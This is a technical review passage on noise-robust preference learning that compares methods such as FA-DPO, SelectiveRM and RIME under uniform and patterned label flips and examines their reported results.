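Here $P$ is the model's probability for the recorded choice, and $h(x)$ contains six features of the pair: the average and the difference of the two answers' lengths, their log-probabilities under the language model, and their rewards implied by DPO. Xu and colleagues chose these features because long or convoluted answers are harder to judge, and a small gap in reward suggests that the choice between the answers was close. Swapping the two answers doesn't change the features.

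Training begins with ordinary DPO, while the model is still learning general patterns. It then alternates between updating the flip rates and updating the language model. FA-DPO thus replaces clean labels with the model's early predictions and the assumption that flips depend on a few simple features.

The method separates hard pairs from mislabelled ones because the derivative of the loss with respect to $\varepsilon_x$ is proportional to $1-2P$, which is zero when the model predicts 50%. Labels on pairs with predictions near 50% therefore have little or no influence on the flip rates, which are learned mainly from pairs on which the model is confident. If labels often contradict the model's confident predictions on long answers, the flip rate rises for all pairs of long answers, including those with predictions near 50%.

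Forward and backward correction differ more when flip rates vary. The next table shows how strongly one label pulls the margin towards the answer it favours when the model gives one answer a 95% chance of winning. For the backward correction, both flip rates are equal.

| Flip rate | Forward, label agrees | Forward, label contradicts | Backward, label agrees | Backward, label contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
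| 2% | 0.049 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| 38% | 0.019 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 2.53 |

The difference in strength affects all pairs equally if they share one flip rate, and changing the learning rate could partly compensate for it. But if each pair has its own flip rate, the difference determines which pairs influence training most. FA-DPO learns mainly from the reliable labels, whereas the backward correction gives the most influence to the most doubtful ones, so it is surprising that CleanRM did better with backward correction. CleanRM's early stopping may have limited memorisation, the main risk of the backward loss.

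When a pair's flip rate is above 50%, FA-DPO trains the model to prefer the answer that the label rejected. In principle, it can therefore handle pairs that annotators usually get wrong, which CleanRM's theorem excludes. But if the early model is wrong about such pairs, FA-DPO may reverse correct labels, as RIME can.

The theory is similarly circular. Xu and colleagues prove that with the right flip rates, the best model on flipped data is also the best on clean data. They also prove that the flip rates converge quickly to the right values if the model already predicts the true preferences. Neither result shows that the model and the flip rates will both become correct when they are learned together.

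### Results when flips follow a rule

To simulate flips, Xu and colleagues created a random logistic model of the same features and reversed every pair to which it gave a flip probability of at least 80%. They adjusted it to reverse the desired share of pairs. FA-DPO's own flip model used only the length features in these tests, so it couldn't reproduce the rule exactly. The table gives the percentage of clean test pairs that a small language model, Pythia-1B, ranked correctly after training:

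| Dataset | Method | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| | Robust DPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| | FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| HH_Golden | DPO | 98.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 |
| | Robust DPO | 96.8 | 87.8 | 56.8 |
| | FA-DPO | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

At 40% flips, robust DPO did worse than plain DPO on both datasets, while FA-DPO lost almost no performance. FA-DPO's result would be implausible with uniform flips, which at 40% leave only as much signal as one twenty-fifth as many clean labels. Here the flips follow a fixed rule, so a method that learns the rule can reverse the flipped labels and use all the data. Real annotators are unlikely to be so consistent, so these figures probably overstate what FA-DPO would gain on human labels.

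The initial DPO stage raised accuracy on HH_Golden with 20% flips from 77–85% to 97–99%.

The benefit for generated text was less consistent. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's win rate against the starting model on UltraFeedback was 69.8%, compared with 67.3% for the next-best method and 64.4% for DPO. On HH_Golden it was 78.6%, compared with 54.1% for the next-best method. With only the datasets' own errors and no added flips, FA-DPO ranked UltraFeedback pairs more accurately than the other methods, but its win rate was no better than DPO's (66.9% against 67.0%).

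### Checking a label against similar answers

SelectiveRM, published in May 2026 by Licheng Pan and colleagues, also works without clean labels, using agreement with similar answers instead. Like CleanRM, which Pan also led, it handles labels on single answers and uses optimal transport, but it drops suspect labels rather than estimating flip rates.

A frozen language model first turns each answer into a vector $z$, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The program then matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions. Matching the label $r_i$ of one answer with the prediction $\hat r_j$ for another costs

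$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j).$$

The program has to match only a share $\kappa$ of the data, and it finds the matches with the lowest total cost. The reward model trains only on the matched data.

Suppose the model gives a group of similar answers a 90% chance of being good. A "bad" label in that group adds a loss of 2.3 to any nearby match, while a "good" label adds 0.11. Where predictions are near 50%, either label adds about 0.7. SelectiveRM will therefore tend to drop labels that contradict a clear local consensus and keep labels on hard cases, where there is no such consensus.

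This depends on similar answers having similar quality, which the theory explicitly assumes. Two answers to a sum can differ by one digit and lie close together, even though one is right and the other wrong. For the examples that SelectiveRM keeps, the theorem bounds the loss on true labels by the matching cost plus the noise remaining in those examples. It doesn't guarantee that the dropped labels are the wrong ones. It also requires a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, but the experiments use cross-entropy, which doesn't.

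SelectiveRM also needs an estimate of the overall noise rate. Pan and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1 minus the share of labels that Cleanlab flags, and their experiments confirm that performance peaks when $\kappa$ is close to the share of correct labels. If Cleanlab overestimated the noise, SelectiveRM would discard correct labels. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, so SelectiveRM would discard about that share.

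Pan and colleagues designed the method for noise that varies from answer to answer, but tested it with fixed flip rates for good and bad answers. With 20% flips in both directions, they measured these values of $R^2$:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Matches all labels, compares meaning | 0.259 | 0.413 | 0.710 |
| Drops labels, ignores meaning | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
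| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Dropping labels without looking at similar answers gives most of the improvement. The comparison of meaning, which is meant to separate hard cases from mislabelled ones, adds only 0.01 to 0.03. The gains for trained policies were also modest. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe answers rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on HarmBench and from 21.7% to 26.8% on FFT.

In the CleanRM experiments, where flip rates varied, SelectiveRM reached an $R^2$ of 0.286 on HelpSteer, 0.458 on UltraFeedback and 0.769 on PKU-SafeRLHF. These were the best results of any method without clean labels, and each was within 0.012 of TrainRef. So clean labels aren't essential when the flips are scattered. But if annotators mislabel a whole group of similar answers in the same way, the wrong labels become the consensus for that group, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. A few clean labels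 in the group could expose the mistake, which is the main reason to pay for them.

### Random replacement compared with reversal

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reward model degrades without noise correction. They used human comparisons with seven grades, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). Their reward model learns six thresholds that divide the difference between two scores into these grades. To add noise, they replaced some of the training labels with random grades.

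A random grade doesn't usually reverse a preference. If the original label favours $A$, three of the seven grades still favour $A$, one is a tie and three favour $B$. The table shows what happens to the labels that originally named a winner, and the reward model's score on RewardBench:

| Labels replaced | Still favour the same answer | Become ties | Reversed | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
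| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 86% | 4% | 11% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 71% | 7% | 21% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 57% | 11% | 32% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 43% | 0.532 |

When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half the labels with random grades, the score fell by 0.086. The random grades cancel out on average, so half of the original signal about which answer is better remains, as it would with uniform flips at 25%. Reversing half the labels would leave no signal, because each answer would then win half the time whatever its quality. With every label replaced, the model scored close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but it would have scored far lower with every label reversed because it would have learned the opposite order.

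In a milder test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one grade. This can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The model scored 0.846 even when they moved every label.

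## Mistakes that follow a pattern: the 2026 tests of RIME and its rivals

CleanRM and FA-DPO account for flip rates that vary from pair to pair, but both are methods for language models. Cheng and colleagues developed RIME, a method for robot control, against uniform flips. They started with uniform flips because these had done the most damage in B-Pref, and they expected a method that could handle the hardest case to adapt to easier ones. Li and colleagues tested RIME, PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF on mistakes that depend on what the teacher is comparing. Some of these mistakes were harder for RIME than uniform flips, and others were easier.

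### Eight patterns

Each pattern is a rule that gives the probability of a flip for any pair of segments.

- **Similar segments.** The teacher confuses segments that look alike. In one version of the rule, the flip probability is $\min(1, 1/D^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the two segments' lists of states and actions. That gives 1% at a distance of 10, 25% at 2, and certainty at 1 or less.
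- **Similar summaries.** This is the same idea, but a neural network first compresses each segment. On Cheetah it reduces 1,150 numbers to 128, and the distance is measured between these summaries.
- **Torque or movement.** The teacher misjudges pairs in which one segment involves much more force than the other, because violent motion looks unstable. The locomotion tasks use the torques on the robot's joints, and the manipulation tasks use the movement of the robot's hand.
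- **Close scores.** The teacher errs on the pairs to which the current reward model gives the most similar total rewards. The argument for this rule is that comparisons that are hard for the model are often hard for people too.
- **Plausible errors.** The teacher errs wherever the wrong label would surprise the reward model least. This pattern is a deliberate attack on RIME's filter, and no real annotator could produce it on purpose without knowing both the right answers and the model's predictions.
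- **Combinations.** Three further patterns mix close scores with similar segments, similar summaries or torque. The program ranks pairs by $\alpha f + (1-\alpha)u$, where $f$ measures the chosen feature and $u$ measures how close the model's scores are.

For close scores and plausible errors, the program flips every label in the worst-ranked share of pairs. With close scores at a 30% rate, for example, the teacher mislabels the 30% of pairs whose scores are closest and labels the rest correctly.

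Ordinary confusion would be milder, because a person who can't tell two segments apart guesses and is right about half the time. They would have to guess on 60% of all pairs to reach a 30% error rate, and even then no kind of pair would have mostly wrong labels.

The torque rule has a different problem. Its printed formula is

$$N(A,B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\text{sign}(\Delta)\log(1+|\Delta|)}},$$

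where $\Delta$ is the average torque in $A$ minus the average torque in $B$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\Delta = 3$, the flip probability is 80%. If the same two segments appear in the opposite order, it is 20%, although Li and colleagues assume that order makes no difference. At equal torque the formula gives 50%. A cap on the number of flips per batch must therefore do much of the work of setting the rate, and the flips may follow torque less closely than the description suggests.

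### Errors that don't look surprising

RIME drops labels with a high loss. How well this works depends on how confident the model is about the pair:

| Model's probability for the better segment | Loss on a correct label | Loss on a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 55% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.51 |

In the original tests with 30% uniform flips, RIME's threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press. If the reward model rates a pair 50–50, a wrong label on that pair passes both thresholds. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because the correct label has the same loss and would be rejected too.

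If the teacher keeps mislabelling such pairs, the model moves towards the wrong order. Once the model's probability for the better segment falls to 40%, a wrong label has a loss of 0.51 and a correct label has a loss of 0.92. With the Button Press threshold, RIME would then keep the wrong labels and drop the correct ones.

This is compatible with Yu's finding that errors near ties do little harm, because the segments themselves hardly differed in that case, whereas here the model's scores hardly differ. Early in training, a reward model may score a stride and a fall equally because it hasn't yet learned the difference. A correct label on that pair would be especially useful, but under the close-scores rule the label is always wrong.

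The plausible-errors pattern first flips labels on pairs that the model already ranks in the wrong order, because the wrong label best fits the model's predictions there. These flips confirm the model's mistakes and remove the labels that would correct them. When the flip rate exceeds the share of such pairs, the remaining flips go to pairs where the model's predicted preference is near 50%, and these overlap with the close-scores pattern. The two patterns tended to affect RIME's returns in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.57.

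Researchers had already found this weakness in image classification. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that methods that select low-loss examples generally work even when noise isn't uniform, but can do considerably worse when errors depend on the example, because correct and wrong labels become hard to tell apart. Gui and colleagues found that selecting low-loss examples may fail unless correct labels outnumber wrong ones in every class.

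*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) points out that patterned noise can leave some kinds of example clean and others very noisy, as when annotators mislabel mostly the poor-quality photographs. With preference labels, even a filter that detects the errors can then drop nearly all the labels on one kind of pair, leaving the reward model with little data for learning how to score it.

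### RIME's results

The experiments covered the same six tasks as the uniform-flip tests, with flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and five runs per setting. These are RIME's average final returns with 30% of labels flipped. (The researchers ran only five of the eight patterns on the manipulation tasks.)

| Pattern | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
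| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 | 2,782 | 1,718 | 2,391 |
| Similar segments | 517 | 381 | 214 | 1,306 | 197 | 851 |
| Similar summaries | 663 | 369 | 230 | – | – | – |
| Torque or movement | 625 | 440 | 216 | 3,477 | 3,897 | 1,477 |
| Close scores | 498 | 182 | 195 | 865 | 1,618 | 860 |
| Plausible errors | 550 | 408 | 85 | 714 | 87 | 814 |
| Similar segments and close scores | 369 | 295 | 156 | 1,124 | 385 | 821 |
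| Similar summaries and close scores | 267 | 433 | 150 | – | – | – |
| Torque and close scores | 338 | 403 | 130 | – | – | – |

On Cheetah, RIME's return was 473 ± 83 with uniform flips and 182 ± 114 with errors on close scores, a gap of more than four standard errors. At a 40% error rate, it was 309 with uniform flips and 2 with errors on close scores, where the agent had learned almost nothing.

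Li and colleagues also counted how often a pattern gave RIME a lower return than uniform flips at the same rate:

| Flip rate | Locomotion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 of 24 (83%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| 20% | 11 of 24 (46%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| 30% | 18 of 24 (75%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| 40% | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

(For manipulation at 20%, the paper's own summary has 53%, but its table of returns gives 67%.)

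These shares are less reliable than they look, because all the patterns on a task are compared with the same five uniform runs. If those runs went badly, every pattern looks easy. This may have happened on Walker, where RIME's return with 30% uniform flips was about half what Cheng and colleagues had reported. Only 11 of 32 comparisons on Walker favoured uniform flips, compared with 30 of 32 on Cheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped.

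The spreads are also large. On Sweep Into, RIME scored 1,331 ± 465 with 20% uniform flips and 1,718 ± 2,078 with 30%, though the extra flips are unlikely to have helped. The locomotion results are weak. If we count only gaps of more than two standard errors, a pattern was harder than uniform flips in nine of 96 comparisons and easier in five, and chance alone would produce about eight such gaps. Seven of the nine harder cases were on Cheetah.

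The manipulation results, which the paper reports in an appendix, are much stronger. A pattern was clearly harder than uniform flips in 28 of 60 comparisons and clearly easier in six, all with the movement pattern. On Button Press with 40% of labels flipped, RIME scored 2,907 with the movement pattern and 1,238 with uniform flips.

The easier cases may be easier because segments with very different movements also tend to differ in reward, so the model is confident about which is better and a wrong label has a high loss. The paper's explanation is that RIME can identify samples with large torques as the noisy ones, but this is less likely because RIME's filter uses only the loss, not torque or movement.

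By similar reasoning, errors on similar segments should do little harm, because such segments usually earn similar rewards. This held on Walker at a 40% error rate, where RIME's return was 360, compared with 120 under uniform flips. It failed on Hammer, where RIME's return fell from 4,058 to 1,378 at an error rate of only 10%. Perhaps small differences in position matter more on Hammer, since a hammer that just misses the nail is in almost the same place as one that hits it.

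The combinations were the hardest patterns in locomotion. One of the three gave the lowest return in 10 of the 12 settings of task and flip rate. However, the researchers tried several mixing weights for torque and close scores and chose one separately for each setting. If they picked the weight that gave RIME its lowest return, that selection would lower the reported return even if the weight had no effect. For example, if each average had a standard error of 45, the lowest of five would typically be about 52 points below the true value.

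The chosen weights seem partly due to such luck. On Cheetah, the weight on torque falls from 0.9 at a 10% flip rate to 0.1 at 40%, while on Walker it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Even with the tuned pattern excluded, one of the other two combinations was the hardest in 7 of the 12 settings, so mixing a feature with close scores does seem to make errors harder to handle. On the manipulation tasks, plausible errors did the most damage in 9 of 12 settings, as expected from an attack on the filter.

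### The same patterns without a filter

If these errors are harmful because they get past RIME's filter, they should do less harm to PEBBLE, which has no filter to deceive. Button Press shows this most clearly:

| Pattern | RIME, 30% | PEBBLE, 30% | RIME, 40% | PEBBLE, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2,782 | 259 | 1,238 | 237 |
| Torque or movement | 3,477 | 290 | 2,907 | 252 |
| Similar segments | 1,306 | 744 | 548 | 211 |
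| Similar segments and close scores | 1,124 | 513 | 362 | 276 |
| Close scores | 865 | 518 | 68 | 293 |

With 30% of labels flipped, RIME's return is more than ten times PEBBLE's when the flips are uniform, but less than twice PEBBLE's when the errors fall on pairs with close scores. At 40%, PEBBLE's return is higher by more than three standard errors. The filter also explains why RIME gained from the movement pattern, which made almost no difference to PEBBLE.

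The other manipulation tasks fit this account. Across the four error patterns tested on both methods, RIME scored lower than it did with uniform flips in 37 of 48 comparisons, and PEBBLE in only 12 of 48. PEBBLE's scores had little room to fall at the higher error rates, but the contrast is just as strong at 10%, where RIME scored lower in all 12 comparisons and PEBBLE in 4 of 12.

The locomotion results are less clear-cut. Errors on close scores also lowered PEBBLE's return on Cheetah, from 466 to 322 at a 30% error rate, though they lowered RIME's by more. Li and colleagues report that errors based on both torque and close scores hurt PEBBLE more than uniform flips did in 91% of cases. That figure matches the locomotion tasks (11 of 12 cases), but the same was true in only 3 of 12 cases on the manipulation tasks.

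### How often RIME came first

The paper concludes that methods without a filter can outperform RIME in most settings. As evidence, it reports that in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, RIME wasn't consistently the best of the four methods.

Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time. So even on these figures, RIME did better than an average method on two of the three tasks. The paper's tables of returns are kinder to RIME still. Each task has 32 settings, made up of uniform flips and seven patterns at four rates, and RIME had the highest average in 6 of them on Cheetah, 16 on Walker and 23 on Quadruped. It therefore missed first place in 81%, 50% and 28% of cases. The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at the higher figures. ("Not consistently the best" might mean something stricter than a lower average.)

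On the manipulation tasks, RIME came first in 33 of the 48 settings with patterned mistakes and in all 12 with uniform flips. It did worst on Hammer, where it came first in only 6 of 16 patterned settings. If the kind of mistake is unknown, RIME is still the best choice of the four methods on most of the tasks, but it may not have the lead it has under uniform flips.

### Whether RUNE is more stable

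Li and colleagues remark that RUNE tends to be the most stable of the four on Cheetah. The next table averages the returns there over the seven patterns that all four methods faced, with the return under the worst pattern in brackets:

| Flip rate | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 576 (522) | 577 (435) | 643 (606) | 383 (334) |
| 20% | 509 (410) | 567 (488) | 565 (520) | 287 (260) |
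| 30% | 357 (182) | 404 (307) | 422 (353) | 183 (156) |
| 40% | 133 (0) | 210 (56) | 197 (119) | 109 (73) |

RUNE has the highest worst-case score at every flip rate, so the remark is accurate for this task. On average, though, it clearly beats PEBBLE only at 10%, and a worst-case score depends heavily on single bad runs. PEBBLE's worst result at 10% was 435 ± 266, with errors on similar segments. It scored 539 with twice as many errors of the same kind, so the lower figure probably reflects one or two failed runs.

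The advantage doesn't carry over to other tasks either. RIME had the best worst-case result on Walker at 20% and 30%, and on Quadruped at 10%, 20% and 30%. Across all six tasks, RUNE scored higher than PEBBLE in 81 of 168 comparisons with patterned mistakes, about half, as expected if RUNE's exploration bonus made no difference. The two were also about even under uniform flips. In both sets of tests, the bonus may have faded too early to matter.

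SURF had the lowest return of the four in 23 of the 28 patterned settings on Cheetah. The paper suggests the extra labels SURF creates amplify the teacher's errors. But that can't be the whole explanation, because SURF beat PEBBLE in 14 of 16 comparisons across the four patterns in the Button Press table.

### A vision-language model as teacher

All these patterns are simulated. To see what errors a real teacher makes, the researchers had three sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL compare images from two tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in Soccer, a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal. They then trained further agents on labels flipped uniformly at random at the same error rates. Higher returns are better, even when they are negative.

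| Task | Model | Labels wrong | Return, model's labels | Return, uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| | 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| | 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| | 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| | 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, the smallest model mislabeled nearly half the CartPole pairs, yet its labels trained a far better agent than labels flipped uniformly at the same rate. Most of its errors were on similar images, for example two poles leaning at nearly the same angle in opposite directions. The reward model could still learn from the pairs that differed clearly.

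Two sets of labels with the same error rate can carry very different amounts of signal. By Yu's rule, 1,000 labels with 45.8% uniform flips carry about as much signal as 7 clean ones. A teacher who tosses a coin on 91.6% of pairs and is always right on the rest has the same error rate, but supplies 84 clean labels in 1,000. The coin-toss labels mostly cancel out, and if they are on near-ties, errors in them matter little anyway.

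The rest of the table doesn't support a general rule. Uniform flips gave the better agent in four of the six comparisons, including the other two on CartPole. The larger models had only one run each, so these differences may be chance. The researchers write that the smallest model led to faster learning than the larger ones, but its final return on CartPole was the lowest of the three.

None of the Soccer agents solved the task. Some of the errors were on pairs where one image was clearly better. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view and preferred the other image. A teacher that makes this mistake every time would teach the agent to avoid scoring.

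Other studies confirm that vision-language models make more mistakes when the images they compare are similar. The Qwen tests adapted their prompts from *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which sorted image pairs by how much their progress on the task differed. Accuracy generally rose with this difference on all seven tasks, most consistently on CartPole, Soccer and a drawer-opening task. In *VARP* (2025), a model that saw only the final images of two nearly identical outcomes chose correctly 68% of the time. When the researchers drew each robot's path onto the image, accuracy rose to 84%.

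A second pattern comes from the order of the images. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) showed a vision-language model every pair in both orders, and on four Meta-World tasks the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Leaving aside ties and pairs on which the model expressed no preference, the better image was first about half the time, but the model chose the first image at most 20% of the time, so at least 30% of its labels must have been wrong.

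That bias may be less harmful than it sounds, because a reward model scores each image separately and its input doesn't include the order. If the order is random, these errors look much like random flips, which RIME handles better. Asking about each pair in both orders would also expose them, since a teacher that always picks the second image would give contradictory answers.

### Giving doubtful labels less weight

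Li and colleagues leave methods designed for patterned mistakes to future work. One such method could give less weight in the loss to labels that are likely to be wrong, but this requires knowing the pattern.

Knowing the pattern of mistakes can help a lot. Suppose a teacher guesses on similar pairs, which make up 60% of the total, and labels the rest correctly. The overall error rate is 30%. If those errors were uniform, 100 labels would be worth 16 clean ones by Yu's rule. Giving the similar pairs no weight leaves 40 clean labels out of the 100. More generally, if the flip rate on a pair is $\varepsilon_x$, the label's expected signal is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon_x$, and weighting the label by that quantity gives roughly the best signal-to-noise ratio.

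That weight is negative when $\varepsilon_x$ is above one half. In the close-scores tests, where every label in the affected group is wrong, the ideal response is to reverse those labels. Giving them zero weight would leave only 70 of every 100 labels in use at a 30% flip rate.

A wrong guess about the pattern does harm. If the errors fall on similar segments but the program gives less weight to pairs with a large difference in torque, it discounts some of the best labels and keeps the bad ones. The program can measure similarity and torque without knowing the right answers, so a few pairs with trusted labels could show whether errors depend on them. FA-DPO learns such a dependence from the noisy labels themselves, but nobody has yet tested it on robot control.

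*DAPPER* (2025) avoids doubtful questions by choosing pairs that are easier to tell apart, which raised the accuracy of GPT-5's labels by about 20% over a baseline of about 60%. This is nearly the opposite of PEBBLE's usual rule, which asks about the pairs on which its reward models disagree most. The drawback is that the reward model may learn less about fine distinctions from easy pairs. Since GPT-5 rarely chose "can't decide" on its own, the researchers had it estimate measurements such as the robot's height in each frame, and recorded "can't decide" whenever a statistical test found no significant difference.

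Two further methods limit the damage from wrong labels without identifying them. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts with a rough reward chosen before training, such as the distance from the robot's hand to the object. Preference labels train only a correction to this reward. The correction stays between −1 and 1 at every step, so wrong labels can't completely override a strong initial reward. The paper reports that this method beat PEBBLE, particularly when labels were few or noisy. However, the same limit prevents correct labels from fully repairing an initial reward that is badly wrong.

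*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses the labels only for reward shaping, which doesn't change the best policy. Even when the labels were not much better than chance, its agents did no worse than agents trained without labels, while agents trained with the method from *RL-VLM-F* did worse. This protection holds whatever pattern the mistakes follow, but it requires a true reward for completing the task, which many users of preference learning don't have.
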